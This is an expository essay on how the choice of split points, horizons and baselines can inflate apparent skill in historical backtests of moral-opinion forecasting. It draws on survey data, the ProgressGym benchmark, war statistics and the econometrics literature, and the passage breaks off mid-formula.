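# Backtest overfitting in tests of moral-change prediction: choosing split points, horizons and baselines

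## What a moral backtest is and which of its settings can be tuned

A moral backtest uses history to check whether a method can predict how moral views change. The tester hides the later part of a historical record from the method, has the method predict the hidden moral positions, and scores the predictions against what people came to think. A prediction about moral opinion in 2050 takes decades to check, but a prediction about 2010 made from data that stop in 1990 can be checked in an afternoon. However, the tester already has the answers and must make several decisions about how to run the test. If the tester makes those decisions after seeing the results, a method with no skill can look good.

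### How the test runs

A moral backtest uses a series of moral positions measured at several dates, such as the share of adults who call some practice acceptable. The tester picks a cutoff, or split point, which is the date that separates the data a method may use from the data it must predict. The horizon is the time between the cutoff and the date predicted. The method produces a forecast, and the tester computes an error score, in the simplest case the absolute difference in percentage points between the forecast and the observed value.

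An error of five points means little on its own, because anybody could have done as well on a question where opinion hardly moved. So the tester also needs a baseline, a simple forecast that a method must beat to show skill. Two common baselines are the no-change baseline, a forecast that the last observed position will persist, and the drift baseline, a forecast that the average past rate of change will continue. The skill ratio is the baseline's error divided by the method's error. A ratio above 1 means the method did better than the baseline, and a ratio of 2 means its error was half the baseline's.

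On an invented survey question, approval was 20% in 1980, 24% in 1990, 30% in 2000, 41% in 2010 and 47% in 2020. The tester sets the cutoff just after the 2000 survey and the horizon at ten years. Given the first three figures, the method forecasts 36% for 2010, an error of 5 points. The no-change baseline forecasts 30% and misses by 11. Approval rose 10 points over the two decades before the cutoff, so the drift baseline adds 5 points for the next decade, forecasts 35% and misses by 6. The skill ratio is 11/5 = 2.2 against no change and 6/5 = 1.2 against drift. The table adds two more runs of the same method on the same question, with errors in brackets.

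| Cutoff | Horizon | Observed | Method | No change | Drift | Skill ratio, no change | Skill ratio, drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 10 years | 41 | 36 (5) | 30 (11) | 35 (6) | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 2010 | 10 years | 47 | 51 (4) | 41 (6) | 48 (1) | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 2000 | 20 years | 47 | 39 (8) | 30 (17) | 40 (7) | 2.1 | 0.9 |

A setting is one combination of cutoff, horizon and baseline. The table holds six settings, with skill ratios from 0.25 to 2.2. A trial is a setting that someone ran and looked at, whether or not they reported it. A tester who reports only one of the six can truthfully write that the method cut the baseline's error by more than half (the best setting) or that its error was four times the baseline's (the worst).

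Walk-forward testing somewhat reduces the role of luck. The tester repeats the test from successive cutoffs, each time using only data from before the cutoff, and pools the errors. Over the two ten-year runs above, the method's average error is 4.5 points, against 8.5 for no change and 3.5 for drift, which gives skill ratios of about 1.9 and 0.8. Averaging the errors before dividing is safer than averaging the ratios, because a single date on which the method was almost exactly right can make the average ratio jump. The tester still has to choose the first cutoff, the spacing between cutoffs and how far ahead to predict.

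All of this assumes that the method uses no information from after the cutoff. A look-ahead leak occurs when such information reaches the method or its designer, and it is harder to keep from the designer. Somebody who knows that American opinion on same-sex relations turned sharply after 1990 can build a method that allows for sharp turns, even if the code uses no later data. One defence is a sealed final period, the last stretch of data, which the tester keeps out of all development and uses to score the method only once.

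### Why anyone runs such tests, and on what records

Much of the recent interest comes from AI research. Language models take their values from existing text and the preferences of present-day annotators. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ProgressGym* that these models could feed those values back to their users on a large scale and entrench them, mistakes included. This is known as value lock-in. Moral changes such as the abolition of slavery worked against such entrenchment in the past, so they want training methods that follow and anticipate moral change. Anyone who proposes such a method has to show that it can anticipate change, and only historical data can provide that evidence quickly.

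In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) work from the theory that an opinion gains ground if generally accepted kinds of argument support it better than they support its rival. They made their predictions before the survey data for 2020 came out, so theirs was a true forecast. A backtest is a weaker substitute because the results already exist and the forecaster may have seen them.

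Moral backtests use two kinds of record, of which repeated surveys are the more familiar. The General Social Survey is a nationally representative survey of American adults run by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. NORC has conducted it since 1972, almost every year until 1994 and every two years since. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, drew 3,110 opinion items from it, with answers from 68,846 people between 1972 and 2021. Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, used the same survey to test forecasts by language models. The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries a common set of questions since 1981, in waves several years apart.

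These records cover thousands of questions but only a few decades. Because answers to related questions tend to move together, the number of questions can make a test seem stronger than it is. A test on a thousand questions from one cutoff still samples only one stretch of one country's history.

ProgressGym, by contrast, covers a very long period in very few steps. Qiu and colleagues collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, including books, legal documents and newspapers, and filtered out scanning errors and editors' notes. They then used a small language model to clean the passages and modernize older English. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they further trained the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, Meta's openly available language model, on that century's text. The resulting 18 models serve as stand-ins for the people of their time. The experiments used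 only the smaller models, for lack of computing power.

The benchmark represents a model's moral position as 19 numbers, condensed from its answers to a questionnaire of 5,104 items. Some of the 19 dimensions concern moral rules, such as the rule against deceiving people. Others concern broader values, such as loyalty to one's group, or the model's general view of the world. Each century is one time step, so the whole record has nine positions in a 19-dimensional space. One of the benchmark's tasks, PG-Predict, presents the centuries in order and scores a method by how close its predictions are to the values of later centuries.

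Nine steps allow at most eight one-century predictions. These predictions also rest on an indirect measurement, and Qiu and colleagues concede that their models can reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. The text is overwhelmingly English. The mix of sources also changes over time, so an apparent moral shift may partly reflect a change in the kinds of documents included.

The starting point is also a problem because Llama 3 had learned from modern text before it was trained on the medieval texts, and some of that earlier learning seems to survive. When asked about the relation between God and the King, the larger 13th-century model answered, "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God." This reads like a modern encyclopaedia and is probably not how a subject of Henry III would have put it. If later values have influenced the early positions,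 a backtest on this record contains a look-ahead leak even before anyone chooses a cutoff.

### How open choices produce apparent skill

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many decisions that arise in collecting and analysing data. In a backtest, the relevant ones are the defensible choices left open until after the results can be seen. To measure how much this freedom raises the false-positive rate, they simulated experiments with no real effect. Both groups, of 20 observations each, came from the same normal distribution, so a test at the usual 5% threshold should report a false effect 5% of the time. They analysed each of 15,000 simulated samples in several ways and counted how often at least one analysis came out significant.

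| Freedom left to the researcher | False positives at the 5% threshold |
|---|---|
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Choose between two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment, or not | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

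None of the four would seem suspicious on its own, but together they make a false finding more likely than not. Even at the stricter 1% threshold, the combined rate of false findings is 21.5%.

Simmons and colleagues also did this with real people. They reported that students who had listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than students who had heard a control song (p = 0.040). Their full account discloses that they had checked the results after roughly every ten participants, left a third song out of the report, and picked the father's age as a control variable from a long list of measures. Without that control, the p-value was 0.33.

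These percentages describe small two-group experiments and don't carry over to a moral backtest. The mechanism does, however, and alternative outcome measures still give more extra chances of a lucky result when they are less correlated. Settings in a backtest often share data. For example, forecasts for 2010 and 2020 from the same cutoff start from the same figures. Forty settings therefore give fewer than forty separate chances of a lucky result, though usually many more than one.

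This problem can arise even when a tester has run only one test, as Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths*. Let *y* be the data, *T* the test and φ the choices that go into it (exclusions, codings and comparisons). A researcher who fixes φ beforehand computes T(y; φ), and the usual error rates hold. A researcher who runs many versions and reports the best is fishing. Gelman and Loken think that most researchers do neither, and instead compute T(y; φ(y)), a single analysis whose details depend on the data. Different data would have led them to a different and equally reasonable analysis. The p-value is then wrong even though no one has fished, because it is valid only if the same analysis would have been run whatever the data.

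Their most relevant example concerns the choice of dates. Two papers published in the same psychology journal in the same year linked women's behaviour to the menstrual cycle. One compared days 6–14 with all other days, while the other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and excluded the rest. Each team found a significant result with its own window, and could have done so without trying another.

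The same thing could happen in a moral backtest. A tester sees the 1980s slump in a chart of American support for legalising marijuana and starts the test in 1990 because the earlier period was "unusual". If the method had handled the slump well, the tester might have kept it in as a hard case. The tester can defend either choice and runs only one test, but the result favours the method in both cases.

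Gelman and Loken add that multiplicity would not be a huge problem if real differences and samples were large and measurement were precise. Survey percentages are fairly precise, but the sample size that matters most in a backtest is the number of separate stretches of history, which is small in the General Social Survey and tiny in ProgressGym.

When these choices go unchecked, they lead to backtest overfitting, which is apparent skill that comes from selecting among trials and vanishes on new data. The term comes from tests of trading strategies. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) define a backtest as a historical simulation of an investment strategy. They distinguish performance on the data used to design the strategy (in-sample) from performance on data not used to design it (out-of-sample). They prove that a fairly small number of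 tries is enough to find a strategy that performs very well in-sample but is worthless out-of-sample.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues demonstrate this in *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (2016) with a program that generates random prices, which contain no real pattern to find. The program tries every combination of entry day, holding period, loss limit and direction of the bet on one half of the data and keeps the best. In their example, the best combination had a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, of 1.59 on that half and −0.18 on the other.

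In ordinary overfitting, a model has enough adjustable parameters to fit the noise in its data. Backtest overfitting can affect even a method with no adjustable parameters, because it comes from the tester's choices. Inspecting the method therefore isn't enough to detect it without knowing what else the tester tried or would have tried.

A moral backtest has many settings to try, including which questions to score and how to prepare the data. Gelman stresses data preparation in a blog post, *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018). For example, Kim and Lee reduced every survey answer to one of two values, which requires deciding which value "sometimes wrong" gets.

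Every moral backtest, however, requires a choice of cutoff, horizon and baseline, whatever record it uses. In the invented example, the ten-year forecast from 2000 had a skill ratio of 1.2 against drift. Changing only the cutoff, to 2010, gives a ratio of 0.25. Doubling only the horizon gives 0.9, and switching only the baseline, to no change, gives 2.2. Even a modest design with five cutoffs, four horizons and two baselines has forty combinations of settings, and a tester could give a respectable reason for choosing any of them.

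## Choosing the split point

Moving the cutoff by a few years can turn a clear win over the baseline into a clear loss, even when the method, data and target date stay the same.

### One survey question from three cutoffs

The General Social Survey asks Americans whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes or not wrong at all. Among people who gave an opinion, 28.8% answered "not wrong at all" in 2000, 42.4% in 2010, 56.6% in 2018, 62.1% in 2021 and about 55% in 2024. The first four figures are calculated from NORC's raw counts for the survey's *homosex* item, which stop at 2022. They differ by about a point at most from the shares in Demo Memo's *not wrong at all 61* (2022).

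A simple method draws a straight line through the last two listed points before the cutoff and extends it to 2024. With a cutoff just after the 2010 survey, the line rises 13 percentage points over the previous ten years and another 18 over the next fourteen, giving a forecast of 60%. The no-change baseline forecasts 42%. The table gives the forecasts from three cutoffs, with errors in brackets and skill ratios calculated from unrounded errors.

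| Cutoff | Line | No change | Observed in 2024 | Skill ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 60 (5) | 42 (13) | 55 | 2.5 |
| 2018 | 68 (13) | 57 (2) | 55 | 0.15 |
| 2021 | 67 (12) | 62 (7) | 55 | 0.6 |

A tester who reports only the first row can claim that a straight line removes 60% of the baseline's error. Even that result is partly luck, because acceptance rose faster than the line until 2021, when the line was about 6 points too low, and then fell below it.

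The fall in acceptance seems to be real, although NORC changed how it conducted interviews in 2021. *Sexual morality*, an analysis of the same survey up to 2024, finds that opposition to same-sex relations dropped by almost 50 points in 30 years and has risen a little since 2020. In a separate series, Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults who call such relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, dropped to 64% in 2023 and has stayed near that level. No method that extended the trend from 2018 or 2021 could have done well. Extending it from 2010 still worked because enough of the rise was yet to come.

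### How much a free choice of cutoff inflates a test

Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, worked out how often a useless method passes a significance test when the tester is free to choose the cutoff. Their simplest case is a series that fluctuates around a constant:

yₜ = β + εₜ

Here εₜ is random noise with variance σ². The method forecasts recursively, predicting each value as the average of all earlier values and updating that average with each new observation. The benchmark always forecasts zero. If β is zero, estimating it only adds noise to the method's forecasts.

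The tester reserves a fraction ρ of the observations for the first estimate and scores the forecasts on the rest. The score is the benchmark's squared error minus the method's, added up over the evaluation period:

D(ρ) = Σ [ yₜ² − (yₜ − ȳₜ₋₁)² ]

where ȳₜ₋₁ is the average of all values up to the previous date. A positive D favours the method. Dividing D by an estimate of σ² gives the test statistic T(ρ). Hansen and Timmermann prove that if β is zero, ρ is fixed and the series is long, T(ρ) follows the distribution of

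√(1 − ρ) · (Z₁² − Z₂²) + log ρ

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The first term is pure luck. It is as likely to be positive as negative, and it spreads less widely when the evaluation period is short. The second term is always negative and is the average price of estimating something that is really zero. It comes to −2.3 if the evaluation starts a tenth of the way through the series, −0.7 if it starts halfway and −0.1 if it starts nine tenths of the way through.

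The accuracy lost by estimating extra quantities varies with the split, so the score a method needs to pass varies too. With two extra quantities to estimate and a split at the halfway point, a method passes at the 5% level if T exceeds 1.87, so it has to beat the benchmark by a clear margin. With a split at 10%, the threshold is −0.24. A method can therefore lose slightly to the benchmark over a long evaluation period and still pass, because a method with no predictive information would usually lose by much more.

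For a single split, the p-value is the share of the null distribution above the observed T, and it is valid if the tester fixed the split ρ before looking at the results. If the tester instead computes a p-value for every split between 10% and 90% of the sample and reports the smallest, a nominal 5% test rejects a true null hypothesis about 15% of the time. Hansen and Timmermann simulated 10,000 series for each case and found that the inflation grows when the method has more predictors than the benchmark.

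| Nominal level | Actual rate, one extra predictor | Actual rate, five extra predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 14.8% | 22.0% |
| 10% | 25.8% | 38.0% |
| 20% | 44.8% | 61.6% |

Searching hundreds of splits carries roughly the same risk of a false positive as running three independent tests, because neighbouring splits share most of their data. Three independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 14% of the time.

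### Late cutoffs and short test periods

A search limited to splits near the end of the sample can produce most of this inflation. Searching only the splits between 80% and 90% pushes the false-positive rate above 10%. When the method has no skill, the smallest p-value is also most likely to occur in that range.

The overlap between test periods helps explain why. Moving the split from 10% to 20% of the sample removes a ninth of the evaluation data, so the result can hardly change. Moving it from 80% to 90% removes half, which makes the new result much closer to an independent test. A few unusual observations, such as two surveys taken just after a court ruling, can also dominate a short test period.

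Early splits, by contrast, give the test more power, meaning a better chance of detecting real skill. If β is not zero, the signal in a suitably scaled version of the test is proportional to √(1 − ρ). That factor is 0.95 for a split at 10%, 0.71 at 50% and 0.32 at 90%, so splitting at 90% leaves about a third of the signal that splitting at 10% does. Holding back a final period reduces power in the same way. Even so, researchers often choose late splits. Hansen and Timmermann quote the advice in Stock and Watson's well-known econometrics textbook to "pick a date near the end of the sample".

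These results don't transfer exactly to moral backtests. They apply to long series, linear forecasts and a relationship that stays constant, whereas the same-sex relations question has a few dozen surveys and at least two turning points. An early cutoff can also leave a method too little history to learn from. ProgressGym has only nine centuries, so I wouldn't expect its false-positive rate to be 15%. I still expect a search over cutoffs to produce false successes, most easily among the last few cutoffs.

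Hansen and Timmermann correct for a possible search over split points by requiring a smaller p-value. The tester computes a p-value at every split and uses the smallest as a new test statistic. Simulating series in which the method has no skill shows how small that minimum usually gets by chance. With one extra predictor and splits from 10% to 90%, the smallest p-value must be below 1.3% to be significant at the 5% level, and below 2.9% at the 10% level. This is strict for a tester who tried only one split, but readers seldom know how many splits a tester tried. Hansen and Timmermann also point out that a research community can collectively search the splits even if each member tries only one.

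Two applications show the effect of the correction. The first concerns monthly returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 1926 to 2010. Hansen and Timmermann tested whether the gap in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds helps to predict returns, compared with a forecast based on the average past return. The gap appeared to help if the evaluation began between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, with p-values consistently below 0.05–0.10, but an earlier or later start gave no significant result. The smallest p-value was 0.034, which rose to more than 0.10 after the correction. For the dividend yield, the smallest p-value was below 0.001, and the result remained significant after the correction.

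The second application compares forecasts of American inflation. The benchmark used the two previous months' inflation, and the richer model added four summary measures drawn from 131 economic series. The p-values were close to 1 for evaluations starting in the 1970s, but dropped sharply for start dates after the Federal Reserve changed its monetary policy in 1979, reaching a minimum of about 0.02. Someone who started in the early 1980s could well have concluded that the extra data helped, but the minimum isn't significant at the 5% level after the correction. Hansen and Timmermann then discarded everything before 1983, in case the policy change had distorted the comparison, and the result was still not significant.

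### The length of the window

Some methods learn only from a recent window of fixed length, such as the last ten years, and move that window forward with each forecast. The window's length also determines when the first forecast can start. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, list the window lengths used in well-known exchange-rate studies. Among those with monthly data, one used 93 months, two used 120 and another used 216. In those with quarterly data, the windows ranged from 42 to 104 quarters. Most of the studies reported results for only one length.

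Rossi and Inoue identify two problems with choosing a window length. A researcher who tries several windows and reports the best result will find predictive ability too often. A researcher who tries only one may miss predictive ability that exists in only part of the sample, because the window is too long or too short to detect it. They propose computing the test for every window length and summarising the results by the largest value or the average, with critical values that allow for the search. To stop researchers from searching over ranges of windows instead, they recommend leaving out the shortest and longest 15% of possible windows.

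Correcting for the search can strengthen a claim. When Rossi and Inoue applied their tests to exchange rates, they found much stronger evidence for economic models than the earlier literature had, in several cases because short windows worked better than long ones. They suggest that relationships between exchange rates and the economy often change, so old data can mislead. Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, give the example of inflation, asking whether a forecaster should use the last 30 years of data or the last ten.

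The trend-line forecast for same-sex relations depended on which surveys the line was drawn through. At the 2010 cutoff, the line used the 2000 and 2010 surveys and skipped those in between. A line through the two most recent surveys, 2008 and 2010, rises by more than 2 points a year and forecasts over 72% for 2024. Its error is about 18 points, compared with 12 for a forecast of no change, so the trend line does worse than the no-change forecast at the only cutoff where it had done better.

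### Showing the result for every cutoff

Kolev and Karapandza (2017), in *Out-of-sample equity premium predictability and sample split–invariant inference*, propose that researchers plot the result for every possible split instead of choosing one. They did this for 21 variables that might predict the return on American shares above the risk-free rate, leaving out splits in the first and last 5% of the data. Each plot shows how the p-value and a measure of forecast accuracy vary with the date at which the evaluation begins.

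The verdict on a variable often changed with the start date. The ratio of dividends to share prices worked as a predictor for early start dates, stopped working for those from around 1973, worked again for those in the late 1990s and failed again from about 2002. Forecasts based on the interest rate on short-term government debt beat the historical average only for start dates up to the early 1970s. An honest researcher who used a single split could have found either variable useful or useless, depending on the date chosen.

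Kolev and Karapandza add two tests that give a single result without depending on the choice of split. One uses the average of the test statistic over all splits, and the other uses the maximum. To assess significance, they simulate 9,999 artificial histories in which the variable predicts nothing and count how often these produce a larger value. They prefer this to ready-made critical values because many economic series change slowly, which distorts the standard formulas. In simulations with 1,200 observations modelled on the dividend-to-price ratio, Rossi and Inoue's tests at the 5% level wrongly rejected the null hypothesis 9.8% of the time with the average and 13.3% with the maximum. Moral opinion also changes slowly, so a tester would do better to simulate than to use ready-made critical values.

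A moral backtest with few cutoffs can show them all in a table. The table below gives predictions, again of the 2024 share for same-sex relations, using NORC's unrounded figures. The line now runs through two surveys, the one at the cutoff and the one closest to ten years before it (the older one if there is a tie).

| Cutoff | Error of no change | Error of line |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 26 | 12 |
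| 2002 | 22 | 12 |
| 2004 | 24 | 9 |
| 2006 | 22 | 14 |
| 2008 | 17 | 3 |
| 2010 | 12 | 7 |
| 2012 | 10 | 4 |
| 2014 | 6 | 13 |
| 2016 | 3 | 13 |
| 2018 | 2 | 13 |
| 2021 | 7 | 13 |
| 2022 | 7 | 10 |

The line has the smaller error for every cutoff up to 2012 and the larger error for every later one. (Its error from 2010 is 7 here and 5 in the first table because extending a trend for fourteen years magnifies the rounding.) Showing the whole table keeps readers from mistaking the result for general skill or general failure. However, all twelve comparisons depend on a single survey in 2024, and adding more rows would not fix that.

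### Cutoffs in longer histories

When a test spans several centuries, moving the cutoff can change the task. For example, a method might have to predict what people in Britain and its former American colonies thought of slavery in 1850. With a cutoff of 1700, it would have very little opposition to slavery to work with. Four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, had signed a protest against slavery in 1688, and the Boston judge Samuel Sewall published a pamphlet against it in 1700. Neither started a movement, and the British slave trade was about to grow enormously.

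By 1800 the record looked very different. An English court ruled in 1772 that a master could not forcibly remove James Somerset, an enslaved man, from the country. The Quakers of Philadelphia forbade their members to own slaves in 1776, and Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780. Campaigners founded a national committee against the slave trade in London in 1787, and by 1792 Parliament was receiving hundreds of petitions against it. The movement had not yet won, but Britain abolished the trade in 1807 and passed an act in 1833 that ended slavery in most of the empire. In the United States, slavery was still legal across the South in 1850.

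Predicting abolition from 1700 requires predicting that a moral movement will arise, whereas from 1800 it requires predicting that an existing movement will continue, which a drift baseline might do. A test from 1800 is worth running, but success in it is not evidence that the method could have predicted abolition from 1700. ProgressGym's century-long steps allow a cutoff near either date but not between them, so anyone reporting results on that benchmark should specify which of the two tasks the method performed. The horizons also differ (150 years and 50), but whether a movement already exists seems to me more important.

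The second case is a split at 1945. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence has declined over the long run and that the decades since 1945 have been a "Long Peace" among the great powers, partly because people in rich countries stopped seeing war as glorious or normal. If he is right, 1945 looks like an obvious cutoff for a backtest on attitudes to war, but only in hindsight. People date the change from that year because no third world war followed, which nobody could have known at the time.

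Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb disputed the statistics in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016). They studied wars over the past two thousand years and found that a few enormous ones account for so many deaths that ordinary averages are unreliable. The true average severity is likely to be at least three times the recorded average. They also found no sign that the chance of a very large war depends on how long ago the last one was. Conflicts with more than ten million deaths were on average more than a century apart, so seventy years without one would be unremarkable.

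Aaron Clauset reached a similar conclusion in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), which covers the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He classed the quarter with the most battle deaths as large wars. Their rate roughly halved, from one every 6.2 years up to 1939 (19 wars in 117 years) to one every 12.8 years from 1940 (five wars in 64 years). If those 24 wars had been equally likely to begin in any year of the period, five or fewer would still have fallen in the last 64 years about 10% of the time. Even this simple calculation overstates the evidence for a decline, because it assumes that 1940 was chosen without looking at the data, and 1940 comes just after an exceptionally violent quarter of a century. Clauset used a fuller model and estimated that the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant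 trend.

In *Statistical sightings of better angels* (2020), Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård replied with a change-point analysis, which treats the date of a break as unknown. They, too, analysed 95 interstate wars, dated from 1816 to 2007. They considered every possible year for a break, adjusted for having searched, and estimated how uncertain the date was. They also modelled the sizes of all the wars, whereas earlier work had concentrated on the largest. They found evidence that the distribution of battle deaths had not stayed constant, and the most likely year for a change was 1950, when the Korean War began.

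These results conflict less than they seem to. Clauset shows that the fall in the number of large wars is too small to rule out chance. Cunen and colleagues find a change in how deadly wars are across the whole range of sizes, and the same record contains more information about that. Their approach is better for anyone who suspects a break, because the test includes the search for the break's date. But a forecaster in 1950 could not have seen a break that statisticians located in 2020, so a backtest that uses that break as a cutoff has a look-ahead leak.

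No two European great powers fought each other between 1871 and 1914. With a split point in 1913, a method that predicted continued peace would have failed within a year, and a tester who knows that history will be tempted to choose a different one.

### Rules for setting cutoffs

The safest rule is to use every feasible cutoff, with feasibility defined only by the amount of data, such as at least ten years of record before the cutoff and a survey at the required horizon after it. The tester then reports the error at each cutoff as well as the pooled result. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) warn in *Evaluating time series forecasting models* that the result of a test from a single starting point can depend on peculiarities of that date. They compared ways of estimating forecast error on 62 real-world series. For series whose statistical properties changed over time, the most accurate estimates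 came from tests that kept the data in their original order.

Applied to the same-sex relations question with a fixed horizon of ten years, that definition allows thirteen cutoffs between 1984 and 2014. The line, drawn as in the last table, predicts better than the no-change baseline from nine of them. Its average error is 9.4 points, compared with 12.8 for no change, which gives a skill ratio of about 1.4. It fails from 1988 and 1990, when it sloped slightly downwards just before acceptance began its long rise. A tester who kept only the cutoffs from 2000 to 2012 could report a ratio of 2.1, and limiting the test to the 21st century would seem reasonable. Choosing the first and last cutoffs therefore needs a rule as much as choosing a single cutoff does.

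The thirteen forecasts cover only four separate decades, and most of the cases where the line predicted better come from one long rise in acceptance. A tester should therefore report the number of non-overlapping periods as well as the number of cutoffs.

Sometimes a tester can use only one or two cutoffs, perhaps because each requires training a language model on older text. The tester then has to choose them by a rule stated beforehand, such as the earliest date with twenty years of data before it or the midpoint of the record. Both rules avoid the short test periods that give the most misleading results. Cerqueira and colleagues also describe drawing cutoffs at random from the feasible range. In a moral backtest, this prevents anyone who knows the history from picking the date, provided the tester draws once and keeps the result.

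## Choosing the horizon

The last section's twelve forecasts of support for same-sex relations all predicted the 2024 survey result, so an earlier cutoff always meant a longer horizon. The trend line beat the no-change baseline at every horizon of twelve years or more and lost to it at every horizon of ten years or less. A tester could report from these results either that the method is good at long-range prediction or that it stopped working after 2012.

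To separate the two explanations, a tester has to vary one setting at a time. With the cutoff fixed at 2010, the line through the 2000 and 2010 surveys has a skill ratio against no change of 4.3 for 2018, 4.2 for 2021 and 1.9 for 2024. The longest horizon gives the weakest result because acceptance fell after 2021. While a trend lasts, however, a longer horizon makes any method that follows it look better.

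### Why a longer horizon favours a trend

Suppose that opinion moves by the same amount m at every step, plus some noise:

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + m + s·εₜ₊₁

The shocks ε are independent, with mean zero and variance 1, so s is the size of the noise in one step. A step can be a year or a century.

After h steps, opinion has moved by hm plus the sum of h shocks. The variances of independent shocks add up, so that sum has variance hs². The no-change forecast misses the whole movement, and its mean squared error is

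hs² + h²m²

The drift baseline estimates m as the average change over the last n steps. This estimate is off by an error with variance s²/n. Projecting it h steps ahead multiplies the error by h and its variance by h², so the drift forecast's mean squared error is

hs² + h²s²/n

The first term is the same for both forecasts, because neither can predict future shocks. The drift forecast therefore wins on average when m² is greater than s²/n, or in other words when nm² > s². The horizon doesn't appear in this condition, so if the drift forecast wins at one horizon, it wins at all of them. The size of the win does depend on the horizon. Dividing the first error by the second gives

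(1 + h·m²/s²) / (1 + h/n)

The table shows this ratio under a strong trend and a weak one, with the drift estimated from five steps (n = 5). Errors are in units of s².

| Horizon (steps) | No-change error, m/s = 0.8 | Drift error | Ratio, m/s = 0.8 | Ratio, m/s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.20 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4.56 | 2.80 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 14.24 | 7.20 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 48.96 | 20.80 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

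With the strong trend, the ratio rises from about 1.4 at one step to 2.0 at four, although the method uses only the average past change. The ratio rises because shocks partly cancel out as they accumulate and the trend does not, so the trend makes up a growing share of the total movement. At very long horizons the ratio approaches nm²/s², which is 3.2 here. These ratios compare squared errors. Their square roots, which compare errors in percentage points, are 1.2 at one step and 1.4 at four.

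The weak trend fails the condition, since 5 × 0.09 is less than 1. Its estimated drift is mostly noise, and projecting it further ahead makes the forecast worse. A tester can therefore also make trend-following look bad with a long horizon, by choosing a question on which opinion has no clear direction.

Beating the no-change forecast once at a long horizon is weak evidence, because simple extrapolation often does so too. If the shocks are normally distributed and m/s is 0.8, the drift forecast comes closer than the no-change forecast in about 63% of single tests one step ahead and 73% of those four steps ahead.

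Real opinion is less regular than this model. Its drift can change, as it did for same-sex relations, and a percentage cannot exceed 100. The line from 2010 would reach 100% in 2052, so its advantage could not keep growing for long. Short records also limit the horizon. In ProgressGym's record of nine centuries, estimating the drift from five steps leaves only three centuries to predict, too few for even one four-step test.

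### Overlapping forecasts

Long horizons also reduce independent evidence. Suppose a tester makes 50-year forecasts starting every ten years from 1800 to 1890. The ten forecasts cover the period from 1800 to 1940, which has room for only two non-overlapping 50-year periods. The forecasts from 1800 and 1810 share forty of their fifty years, so a single upheaval in the 1830s would affect both.

The model above shows how much this matters. Let U be the change in opinion over a 50-year period, and suppose that a method always adds a fixed amount c to the last observed position. The no-change forecast has a squared error of U² and the method has one of (U − c)², so the method's advantage is

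U² − (U − c)² = 2cU − c²

This advantage is proportional to U, so the advantages of two forecasts that share four of their five decades have a correlation of 0.8. The correlation falls by 0.2 with each additional decade between the cutoffs and reaches zero when they are fifty years apart.

For N forecasts, each h steps ahead, the variance of the average advantage is the usual variance for independent tests multiplied by

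1 + 2·[(1 − 1/N)ρ₁ + (1 − 2/N)ρ₂ + … + (1 − (h−1)/N)ρₕ₋₁]

where ρₖ is the correlation between forecasts whose cutoffs are k steps apart. With ten forecasts and steps of a decade, the factor is 4.2. The ten forecasts are worth about as much as 2.4 independent ones (10/4.2), and the correct standard error is about twice what the usual formula gives. An average advantage that seems to be 2.4 standard errors above zero, and so comfortably significant, is really less than 1.2 above it.

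Adding more cutoffs in the same period doesn't help. Forecasts from every year between 1800 and 1890 would make 91 tests, but their simple average would still be worth only about two independent ones.

Economists usually handle this problem with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, count it among the seminal contributions to out-of-sample evaluation. The test takes the difference between the two forecasts' losses at each cutoff, averages these differences and divides the average by a standard error that accounts for correlations between differences up to h − 1 steps apart. Positive correlations increase the standard error and reduce the apparent significance.

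With ten forecasts, however, the tester has very little data to estimate four correlations, and the calculated variance can even be negative. In 1997, David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a small-sample correction that reduces the test statistic by almost half in this case. The tester can also simulate histories in which the method has no skill, as Kolev and Karapandza did, and make the same ten overlapping forecasts in each.

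### A score that ignores dates

PG-Predict, the ProgressGym task that scores methods on later centuries' values, has no fixed horizon. In each round, the method receives preference data from one century and produces an updated language model. The benchmark then uses cosine similarity to compare that model's 19 value scores with those of the models that represent each century. Cosine similarity equals 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and falls as their proportions diverge.

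The scoring rule adds up the following quantity over all rounds n and all starting centuries m:

the largest similarity between the model from round n and any century k, where k ≥ m
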